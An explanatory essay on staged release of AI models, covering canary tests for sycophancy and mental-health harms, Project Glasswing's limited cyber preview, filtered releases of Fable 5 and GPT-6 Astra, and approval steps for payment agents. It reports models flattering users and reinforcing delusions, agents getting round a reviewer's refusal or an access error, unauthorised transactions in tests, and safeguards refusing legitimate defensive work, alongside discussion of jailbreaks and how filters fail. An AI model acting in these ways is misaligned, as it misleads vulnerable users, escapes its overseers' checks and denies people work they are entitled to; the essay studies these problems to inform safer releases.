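OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a canary group of 100,000, that would be about 70 people a week. Many of them would show these signs with any model, so the company needs to know whether the new one increases the number. If it rose from 70 to 80, the company could not distinguish the rise from chance. Deaths are much rarer, and no company should wait for enough of them to reach a statistical conclusion.

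These conversations are also hard to find. OpenAI estimated that 0.01 per cent of messages show such signs, so even a fairly accurate system would flag many more harmless messages than real cases, as with the detector for GPT-2's text.

Adversarial testing helps because testers can create a dangerous situation instead of waiting for one. Before release, OpenAI tests models on conversations chosen as likely to produce a bad answer, but the failure rate in such a test is a poor guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use. The standard for a good answer is also uncertain. Clinicians who rated the same answers agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so a difference of a few points between two versions may mean little.

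### Effects that appear only at scale

Each of these harms can come from one person's use of a model. Other harms depend on how many people have it, so a company cannot detect them in a small stage, however carefully it measures. OpenAI touched on this in its second post-mortem when it wrote of "so many people depending on a single system for guidance".

Suppose two bookkeepers check each other's work and both ask the same assistant about a tax rule. The old model answers correctly, but the new one gives everyone the same wrong answer. If a random 1 per cent of users have the new model, both bookkeepers will have it in only 1 pair in 10,000. When only one has it, the other gets the right answer and they can catch the mistake. After full release, both get the wrong answer every time. Full release therefore multiplies the number of people with the new model by 100, but the number of mistakes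 that escape the check by 10,000.

The company could find this fault by giving the new model to whole firms instead of random individuals, since both bookkeepers would then be in the canary group. The comparison would be less precise, because firms differ. Testing by firm would also miss effects that involve a whole market. If 1 per cent of users follow the same tip to sell a share, its price may not move, but it may fall sharply if all users do.

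Attackers who share jailbreaks create a similar problem. A jailbreak is a way of wording or structuring a request that gets round a model's refusals. Suppose one user in a million would discover a new jailbreak in the first week. A canary group of 100,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of including such a person, whereas 10 million users would include about ten. Only one of them needs to post the method online for anyone to reuse it. People also have less reason to look for a jailbreak that works on only 1 per cent of accounts.

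Tests with known jailbreaks, like those in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, cannot show whether new ones will work. Paying skilled people to search for new jailbreaks is more useful. But far more people will look for them after release, so the developer also has to be able to change its filters quickly.

Scale may explain why the public noticed GPT-4o's flattery although the A/B test did not reveal it. People in an A/B test see only their own conversations. After the full release, users posted examples, such as a reply that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential, and others could recognise the same flattery in their own chats.

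### Whether the new checks work

OpenAI has since published several measurements of the behaviour it missed. All the figures below come from OpenAI's own tests on fixed or deliberately difficult conversations.

| Published | What the test measured | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Sycophancy score (lower is better) | GPT-4o: 0.145 | GPT-5: 0.052 |
| October 2025 | Desired answers, emotional reliance | GPT-5, August: 50% | GPT-5, October: 97% |
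| October 2025 | Desired answers, other mental health | GPT-5, August: 27% | GPT-5, October: 92% |
| October 2025 | Desired answers, self-harm and suicide | GPT-5, August: 77% | GPT-5, October: 91% |

OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests of GPT-5, and found it 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users than with GPT-4o. This is the most direct fix, because it adds a measure of sycophancy at the stage where OpenAI had missed the problem.

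The table also shows that this repair was narrow. The August version of GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o on sycophancy, but gave the desired answer only half the time on the test for emotional reliance that OpenAI published in October. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it said it was still working towards reliable benchmarks for emotional dependency, and it did not add emotional reliance to its standard tests for future releases until October.

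The tests have become more demanding since then. OpenAI's system card for its August 2026 update to ChatGPT includes mental health tests with adversarial simulated users and, for the first time, dedicated tests for users under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a broader set of 1,215 synthetic conversations, which the company published in September. More than half involve no acute problem. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* cautions that OpenAI designed the test, chose its own model to grade the answers, and published the results.

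Newer models also did better in independent tests. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of models from several developers. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o and two other older models. Transluce could test the older models only through their APIs, so the chat apps may have behaved differently. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that models still helped with tasks such as writing farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent.

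In October 2026, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

It is fairly clear, then, that newer models are less sycophantic, but the checks before release may not be the reason. Better training could have produced the same improvement without them. A version that OpenAI held back because it failed one of these tests would be stronger evidence that the checks helped, but the table only includes versions that OpenAI released.

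## Giving selected users access first

A random canary group helps a developer find faults that could affect any user, but it is a bad choice for a model that is good at breaking into computers, because 100,000 random users may include several people who would use it for attacks. In a limited preview, the developer chooses who gets access first. If a model is useful to both attackers and defenders, the preview is meant to let defenders repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.

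### Why defenders need a head start

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use, for example to steal data or take control of a machine. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. The defender has to find the same flaw, write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else, ship it, and wait for people to install it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) cites an average repair time of about 63 days for the software sector. The patch can even help the attacker, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what the defender changed.

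Security researchers already give defenders extra time. By convention, someone who finds a flaw tells the maintainer privately and publishes the details 90 days later, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. This protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. Once anyone can search for flaws cheaply with an AI model, a private report gives defenders less time. Landolt and colleagues argue that the decision about timing therefore moves to the AI developer, who can give defenders the model first.

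### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside organisations that would use it for defensive security work: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

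Anthropic expected the partners to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and to simulate attacks on their own systems. It offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days. The partners agreed to share what they learned with each other as far as they could.

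Anthropic had already used the model to find old flaws in well-tested software. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another, in the video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

In June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

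Anthropic made general release conditional on having filters that could reliably block the most dangerous uses of models as capable as Mythos Preview. In June it said that, to its knowledge, no developer had such filters yet. It set no target for repairing flaws, so the preview could have ended with most of them unfixed, or continued long after defenders had fixed the important ones.

### What defenders repaired

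The best-documented success is Mozilla's. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla had found with an early version of Mythos Preview, according to its *The zero-days are numbered*. Earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 such fixes in Firefox 148.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary browsing could trigger the flaw. The total doesn't mean that there were 271 ways to break into a computer, because an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over the browser, and Mozilla does not generally write exploits to see which ones would work.

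The comparison with 22 also overstates the difference between the two models. After the first batch of fixes, Mozilla built a system that had a model examine one file at a time, then write and run a test case to prove each suspected flaw. Mozilla credits both the better model and the better technique, and says the new system had already found an impressive number of flaws with Opus 4.6. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run both models in the same system on the same code.

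Fixing the flaws still took a lot of human work. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code. Mozilla had the advantages that its own engineers know the code and that it can release a new version itself.

Many open-source projects depend on volunteers. By 22 May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 flaws rated high or critical, of which maintainers had patched 75. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) says the number patched was low partly because most of the 90-day windows were still open and partly because maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The figures for flaws of all severities come from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), with the May values as Openwall (2026) recorded them.

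| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the true backlog is probably smaller. There is another queue before the reports go out. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route. (Anthropic sent the other 3,225 reports directly, without the same check.)

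In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for the vulnerability data seller VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings in its fifth month. He counted 202 fixed findings, while the dashboard showed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. In Anthropic's own figures, reviewers confirmed the rating for 62 per cent of the 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Counts of "severe" flaws based on the model's own ratings are therefore too high, perhaps by a third or more.

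The security writer Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, because a description of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It partly addresses the complaint by publishing a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the text. When it later publishes the finding, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text is the same. Until then, outsiders cannot use the hash to judge whether the flaw is serious.

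### A game model of the head start

Landolt and colleagues treat the release as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. The game lasts 48 rounds, each representing one week. The developer moves first and chooses a window *W*, the number of rounds in which only the defender has the new model. With *W* = 0, the defender and attacker both get it at once. The developer can also withhold it from both for the whole game.

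The defender and the attacker then race to patch or exploit up to three vulnerabilities. Each takes one action per round, and its chance of success depends on that player's AI model. The defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The share of protected users then grows by about 11 percentage points a week, so protection is complete after nine weeks. The attacker can either find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. With a working exploit, the attacker can strike every round, and each strike does one unit of damage multiplied by the share of users still unprotected.

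The developer wants the highest value of:

payoff = defender welfare − *c* × *W*

Defender welfare is a negative number that combines the damage with a small penalty for the defender's work. The delay cost *c* is the developer's loss for each week it withholds the model. To find the best window *W*, Landolt and colleagues work backward from the last round to the first, finding each side's best move in every possible situation. They repeat this for every window and pick the one with the highest payoff.

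A step that succeeds with probability *p* each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, the estimated probabilities are 0.31 for finding a flaw and 0.26 for writing an exploit, so the attacker needs about 3.2 + 3.8 = 7 weeks. The defender has probabilities of 0.31, 0.31 and 0.37 for finding, patching and testing, and needs one more week to ship, which makes about 10 weeks. The same calculation for the other models, leaving out the attacker's route through the patch, gives these averages:

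| Model that both sides use | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| o4-mini | 23 weeks | 21 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |

Better models speed up both sides, but the attacker has fewer steps, and the estimated gains in writing exploits are especially large. As a result, the attacker finishes before the defender instead of after. Users also install patches no faster than before. In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34, while defender welfare barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22.

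If only the defender gets Mythos Preview and the attacker stays on Opus 4.6, the defender averages 10 weeks and the attacker 12, so the defender is ahead again. Welfare rises to −9.47 and attack frequency falls to 0.26. The main argument for a limited preview is that, in this game, defenders benefit from having a better model than attackers but hardly benefit when everyone has one.

A permanent gap would cost the developer too much, so a temporary one is best. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two vulnerabilities, the best length was 24 rounds, or about 168 days. Compared with immediate public release, a gap of that length improved welfare by 3.48 and lowered attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27.

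Landolt and colleagues also varied the estimated probabilities at random, with 150 draws for each of four successive upgrades. Early defender access was optimal in 80 per cent of draws for the small step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the lowest share, and in 95 per cent for Mythos Preview, the highest. A limited preview, like other forms of staging, therefore seems most useful when a new model is a big advance.

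### What the result depends on

The 168-day figure depends heavily on choices that Landolt and colleagues had to make without data. With one vulnerability instead of two, the best window falls from 24 weeks to 12. They had no public figures for the cost of delay, so they chose a value for which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. A higher cost would shorten the window. They say the calibration supports the strategy rather than a precise duration.

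The success probabilities came from a panel of five simulated experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, all run on GPT-5.1. The panel read benchmark results and estimated how often each step would succeed in a week. Five characters played by one model probably share its errors, so their disagreement understates the real uncertainty, and the range of 80 to 95 per cent is less certain than it looks. The window is too long if the panel overestimated how much Mythos Preview helps attackers, and too short if it underestimated this.

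Glasswing provides a rough check on the panel's estimate of how fast defenders patch. At the panel's rates for Mythos Preview, a defender working on a known flaw would almost always ship a patch within 23 weeks. Open-source maintainers had received 1,596 reports by 22 May. About 23 weeks later they had patched 629 flaws, some of which may have been reported after that date, so they had patched at most 39 per cent of the original 1,596 unless many fixes went unnoticed. The panel was far too optimistic about volunteers with a queue of reports. Slower patching favours a longer window, because more users are still exposed in each week that the attacker has to wait.

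In the game, the attacker has no access until the window ends, though real attackers might get in earlier by stealing a partner's password or bribing an employee. This assumption makes early access look more protective than it is, and so favours holding a preview and making it long.

Leaving out rival models has a similar effect. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and the UK's AI Security Institute has found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performs at a similar level in its cyber evaluations. If attackers could use a rival's model freely from week 10, the developer would still lose by waiting through the last 14 weeks of a 24-week window, but the wait would protect hardly anyone. (Competition also changes how much a developer loses by waiting, which is a separate question.) Since the developer does not control when the head start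 ends, it has a reason to start the preview early and include more defenders.

The game also has no filters, so the attacker gets everything the defender has when the window closes. Anthropic instead kept Mythos 5 for vetted users and published its system card for Fable 5, the filtered version, on 9 June, nine weeks after it announced Glasswing. OpenAI similarly restricted some of GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions. If such filters work, defenders keep an advantage after the public release, and the developer can release sooner. Leaving filters out of the game makes the recommended window too long.

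These biases mostly affect the length of the head start. The case for giving some head start depends on only two claims: that repair takes longer than attack, and that most attackers cannot get an equally good model elsewhere. The first is well supported. The second was plausible in April 2026 but has become less so with each rival release.

### Whether early access is fair

Critics object that early access helps organisations that are already powerful. A commenter on the forum post *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard* argued that any vetting process will end up trusting established organisations and whoever they vouch for. He added that government agencies that break into computers would pass, while many of their targets would not. Anthropic's choice of countries gives the objection some support. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing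 the Financial Times, describes the countries in the June expansion as friendly to the United States.

Giving selected organisations access first can also protect people who never had the model, because a patch for widely used software protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. If only 200 organisations can have the model, it makes sense to choose those whose patches reach the most users. This argument is strong for Microsoft or the Linux Foundation but weaker for a bank that mainly secures its own systems while smaller banks wait, though the bank's customers do benefit.

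The objection is stronger if the head start never ends. On 6 October, Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move to a "Specialized Access" tier in its Cyber Verification Program, which offers three levels of access to qualifying security professionals. More people can now apply, but the gap between vetted users and everyone else has become lasting. The commenter expected this to deter defenders more than attackers, because a busy defender may not bother to apply, while a determined attacker has a strong reason to get past the checks.

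Large partners could search their own code and assign staff to repair it, but many small software maintainers were volunteers who received reports from Anthropic and had to find time to fix the flaws. Companies that used Anthropic's publicly available Opus 4.7 on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic has offered maintainers money and access to its models. In August it added a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Credits can help a maintainer draft and test a patch, but they do not pay for the hours the maintainer spends reviewing it.

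Holding reports back until maintainers can handle them is risky because other people may find the same flaws. VulnCheck reports that a company called AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before they heard from Anthropic. The other finders in these cases were friendly, but an attacker could also find a flaw first. Paying experienced engineers to write and review patches would reduce the backlog without keeping flaws secret for longer.

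Leaks become more likely as the group grows. If each partner independently had a 1 per cent chance of letting an attacker in during the preview, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40 per cent with 50 partners and 87 per cent with 200. Before the launch, a misconfigured publishing system at Anthropic leaked a draft blog post about the model, though not the model itself, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Partners use Mythos Preview through Anthropic or a cloud provider, so Anthropic can close an account that someone is abusing, which it could not do if partners had copies of the weights. The attacker would still keep anything they had learned before the account was closed.

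Some people suspected that the restriction was a marketing device. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) describes a debate in April over whether Mythos Preview was a real threat or Anthropic was hyping a fairly normal advance. Scarcity attracts attention, and also makes a company's claims harder to check. Garrity reports that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used program curl, received five findings, of which one was a real vulnerability, one an ordinary bug and three false alarms.

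Other evidence suggests the advance was real. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks, and Mozilla published a sample of its bug reports. A restriction can be sensible even if it is also good publicity. Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, but few attackers are elite researchers, and the rest would gain a great deal from such a model.

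### The Glasswing Standard

The *Proposal* would make early access a standard step before every major release. Developers and the government would agree on a common group of organisations, which would get each new model for two or three months and report regularly on whether they considered it safe. At first these reports would be advisory, and the organisations would have no authority or liability. Over time, outsiders could compare the reports with what happened after release and learn whose judgement to trust. Later, a release might need approval from a large majority of the group or from a government body. OpenAI has already held an early-access preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

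This would address some of the complaints about Glasswing, because the developer would no longer choose the partners alone and its claims would be assessed publicly. The post also suggests rotating the membership so that no group keeps the advantage. The commenter doubted that this would help much, because the replacements would be similar organisations with similar interests. He also pointed out that Glasswing members were given the model as a tool and were not asked to approve it. Members who find flaws in Firefox learn little about whether the model's filters will stop an attacker.

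Another problem with a vote by early users is that an organisation that benefits from exclusive access has a reason to say the model is not yet safe, since a delay extends its advantage. The author wants members with an interest in both security and economic growth, but that does not remove this motive. Setting a maximum length for the preview would limit it, as would letting organisations outside the group take part in the decision.

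The author also suggests that a model may be ready for release once few new bugs are being reported. Anthropic had 37,966 candidate findings in open-source software by November, so this could take years, and attackers might well get a rival's model before then. A narrower condition would be more practical. The developer could name the most widely used programs at the start, then widen access once their maintainers had patched the severe flaws and most users had installed the patches, or on a fixed date if that came sooner.

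## Releasing a model with some functions held back

A developer can release a new model widely but hold back the functions it considers dangerous. Unlike a limited preview, which keeps the model from almost everyone, this lets people use it for tasks such as writing reports or tidying spreadsheets. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and OpenAI did it with GPT-6 Astra in September. Both companies also placed fewer restrictions on selected users.

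### Ways to restrict a model

Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines certain requests. The model can be stricter with some users than with others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a second, stricter setting for accounts the company considers risky, in which Astra declines most cybersecurity requests that could serve either attack or defence.

Classifiers are separate programs that check requests and answers. For Astra, a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower one examines them and blocks answers that break OpenAI's rules. For riskier uses, OpenAI also monitors the numerical activity inside the model. If that activity suggests a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text while another check determines whether to block it.

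Neither method can distinguish a hospital's security team from a criminal who sends the same request, so the developer also needs identity checks. OpenAI's Daybreak programme offers verified defenders looser filters, and individual members have had to use hardware security keys since 1 September, according to National CIO Review's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI*. A key protects the account if someone steals the password, but it doesn't stop a member from misusing their own access.

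The developer can also limit what people do with the model. It can withhold a web browser or a command line, refuse fine-tuning, cap spending, or stop a task after an hour. OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue*, a page for programmers, lists web search, running commands and operating a computer among the permitted functions, but not fine-tuning. OpenAI also caps requests at between 500 and 15,000 a minute, and the cap rises automatically as a customer spends more. Such caps would therefore do little to slow a well-funded attacker.

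### From drafting to acting alone

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. Someone also has to decide which of an agent's actions need a person's approval, for example when a company wants an agent to pay its suppliers.

At first, the agent only reads invoices and drafts payments, and an employee makes each payment. The company should record how often employees correct the drafts and what they correct, since a wrong amount matters more than a clumsy description.

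Next, the agent makes the payment itself once an employee has approved it. The company needs to know whether the agent asks for approval whenever it should, and whether employees notice a bad request. It can test the employees by including a few false invoices among the requests. If they approve those, a low rejection rate is no evidence that the agent is reliable.

Finally, the agent pays some invoices alone. If employees have carefully checked 3,000 payments and found no serious error, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 1 in 1,000. At 500 payments a day, that could still mean a serious error every other day. With a limit of £100 per payment, the average loss at that rate would be at most £50 a day. The company can therefore let the agent make small payments alone long before it has enough evidence to trust the agent with large ones. It also needs a daily spending limit, in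 case many errors come at once, and should keep checking a random sample of payments.

OpenAI has tested something close to the middle step. It ran models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, with and without a rule telling the agent when to ask for approval. The table shows how often things went wrong.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no rule | GPT-5.6 Sol, with rule | Astra, no rule | Astra, with rule |
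|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The rule helped Sol, the older model, much more than Astra, and it did not reduce Astra's data leaks at all. An agent can only ask about a step it recognises as risky, and copying a file into the wrong place may not seem risky. These tests were deliberately difficult, so the rates in ordinary work should be lower. The tests don't show whether real employees would read the requests before approving them.

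A second model can take over some approvals. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model reviews certain commands that would run outside the sandbox, the restricted area where the agent normally works. In tests that began just after the reviewer had refused a command, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs and Astra in none. But when the obstacle was a warning or an access error in the workplace software, Astra looked for another route in 19 per cent of runs and Sol in 64 per cent. A spending limit that the bank enforces is therefore safer than one that exists only in the agent's instructions.

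### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, after several weeks of delay, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal. In one test, Astra took 29 hours to break into a web browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official version.

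OpenAI released the model two days later. Ordinary users could have it review code for security problems but not write exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of "alpha testers" had full access to its cybersecurity functions. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that they included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI would not name them.

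OpenAI's programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers specially trained models for work such as testing exploits. OpenAI told reporters it would widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". This gate is vague because OpenAI did not say how much misuse or how many mistaken refusals would be too many.

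In OpenAI's tests, Astra under ordinary safeguards completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92 per cent. For simulated attacks on a system, the figure rose from 7.4 to 76.9 per cent. On a separate test of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits, Astra completed only 3.5 per cent even with Daybreak Blue. The Next Web reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model in Daybreak Red, had completed 95 per cent on the same test.

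In the most widely quoted comparison, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of hostile cybersecurity prompts without help from classifiers, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. The comparison favours Astra because other models had written the prompts to get past earlier GPT models. But half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise them all.

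A refusal rate of 91.5 per cent is less reassuring when an attacker can try again. If ten different prompts each had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, there would be a 59 per cent chance that at least one would work. With Sol, the chance would be more than 99 per cent. In the released product, the attacker would also have to get past the classifiers, and OpenAI could restrict or close the account after repeated attempts.

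It is unclear whether or when Daybreak Blue customers received Astra with the looser filters. An undated OpenAI page for programmers lists GPT-5.6 Sol, not Astra, as the tier's default model. The clearest widening of access came on 5 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes it as an Astra model. Only a limited number of Daybreak Red customers could use it at first, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber does better than Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. The release gave some defenders a stronger tool but did not itself loosen Astra's restrictions for anyone.

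### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity filters, for the partners in Project Glasswing. It later suspended and restored both. Fable's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic tells the user whenever Opus 4.8 answers in Fable's place.

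Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is much better for the user than a refusal. Using Opus may also be safer than relying on Fable to refuse, because a weaker model can give less help with a harmful request. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 cannot reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests. That may be true of the hardest attacks, but Opus can still do harm, since companies had already used Opus 4.7 to find and fix thousands of flaws in their own code.

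Anthropic also separated permissions by subject. It planned to let selected biology researchers use Fable without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters still on. That way, someone who stole a researcher's account would not also gain a hacking tool.

Fable switched to Opus in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and Anthropic says that in the rest it performed about as well as Mythos. But the rate varied widely between users, because Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. If 4 per cent of sessions were about biology and nearly all of them triggered the filter, the overall rate could still be below 5 per cent even though biologists hardly ever received an answer from Fable. Anthropic said it had accepted overly broad filters so that it could release the model sooner.

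### Whether to hold back fine-tuning and scaffolding

An earlier proposal covered any model that might be noticeably better than existing ones at some harmful task. The developer would first release the model without access to fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding, and use this period to find and fix problems. Scaffolding is software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and try again after a failure. It can help a model succeed at long tasks it would otherwise fail, and fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so either can make a model more dangerous than it was when the developer tested it. Alternatively, the developer could give fuller access to trusted users, or to a group of other users small enough for its staff to watch closely.

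Holding back scaffolding has a limited effect because customers can build their own. Anyone who can send a model requests through an API can write a program that sends the next request automatically. The developer can still keep its own best scaffolding private, or offer the model only in its own app for a while. Rate limits and monitoring can also make some kinds of scaffolding harder to use. Fine-tuning is much simpler to withhold, since it normally takes place on the developer's servers.

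The proposal gave staging only limited support. It argued that staging would be unnecessary for a developer whose tests reliably brought out dangerous capabilities, who left a safety margin in case they did not, and who was good at resisting jailbreaks and monitoring use. It still favoured some staging because no developer seemed to be doing all of this very well, but it treated most other precautions as more important.

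Holding functions back adds little protection against misuse if a model's other safeguards work. But a developer can't tell from its own tests what those tests have missed. Before the Astra launch, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it had to add further protections. In a brief period of testing, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, one that works on many different requests. These results suggest that neither company's safeguards were good enough to make staged release unnecessary.

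### Problems with holding functions back

When OpenAI held back the largest GPT-2, the public had only smaller models, and no prompt could give those models the largest one's abilities. Every Fable user, by contrast, sends requests to a model with the abilities of Mythos, and only the safeguards keep them from using all of those abilities. Anthropic's outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but 10,000 users who each spent an hour looking would together search for about ten times as long.

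Several safeguards are better than one if they fail in different cases. If a model refuses 91.5 per cent of hostile prompts and a classifier independently catches 90 per cent of the rest, fewer than 1 in 100 get through. If the same wording gets past both, the classifier adds no protection. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason.

Stricter safeguards also block more legitimate work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for Sol, but also blocked 4.7 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1 per cent. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face's staff tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but Forlini reports that the models refused and the company turned to an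 open Chinese model instead. Some security researchers similarly complain that Daybreak Blue blocks legitimate work, while attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

The developer may also learn little from the early stage about the functions it has held back. From months of ordinary use, OpenAI can learn how often Astra's filters interrupt honest work and which jailbreaks people try. It can learn hardly anything about how Astra behaves while writing exploits, because the model refuses almost all such requests. Only the testers can provide that evidence, but people who protect power stations are unlikely to use the model as a criminal would. To learn about misuse, OpenAI would have to pay experts to attack test systems with the unrestricted model.

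## Releasing often in small steps

OpenAI bases its approach to releases on the idea that a developer learns most about a model when people use it. It calls this approach iterative deployment, and releases models in steps so that the company and society can learn from each one before a more capable one arrives. Between August 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI released a new leading model roughly every two months.

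### OpenAI's reasoning

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues for releasing weaker AI systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI did not want to build AGI in private and release it only at the end, because it hoped to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". Most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, it argued, so planning without experience of running weaker systems was very difficult. A gradual transition would also give people and governments time to see what the systems could do, adapt the economy and introduce regulation.

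Two years later, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden break, which had led to its caution over GPT-2. It now expected a series of increasingly useful systems, with the developer learning from each one how to make the next one safe. If that is right, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". But OpenAI said it might restrict a very risky model to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies that the model had developed.

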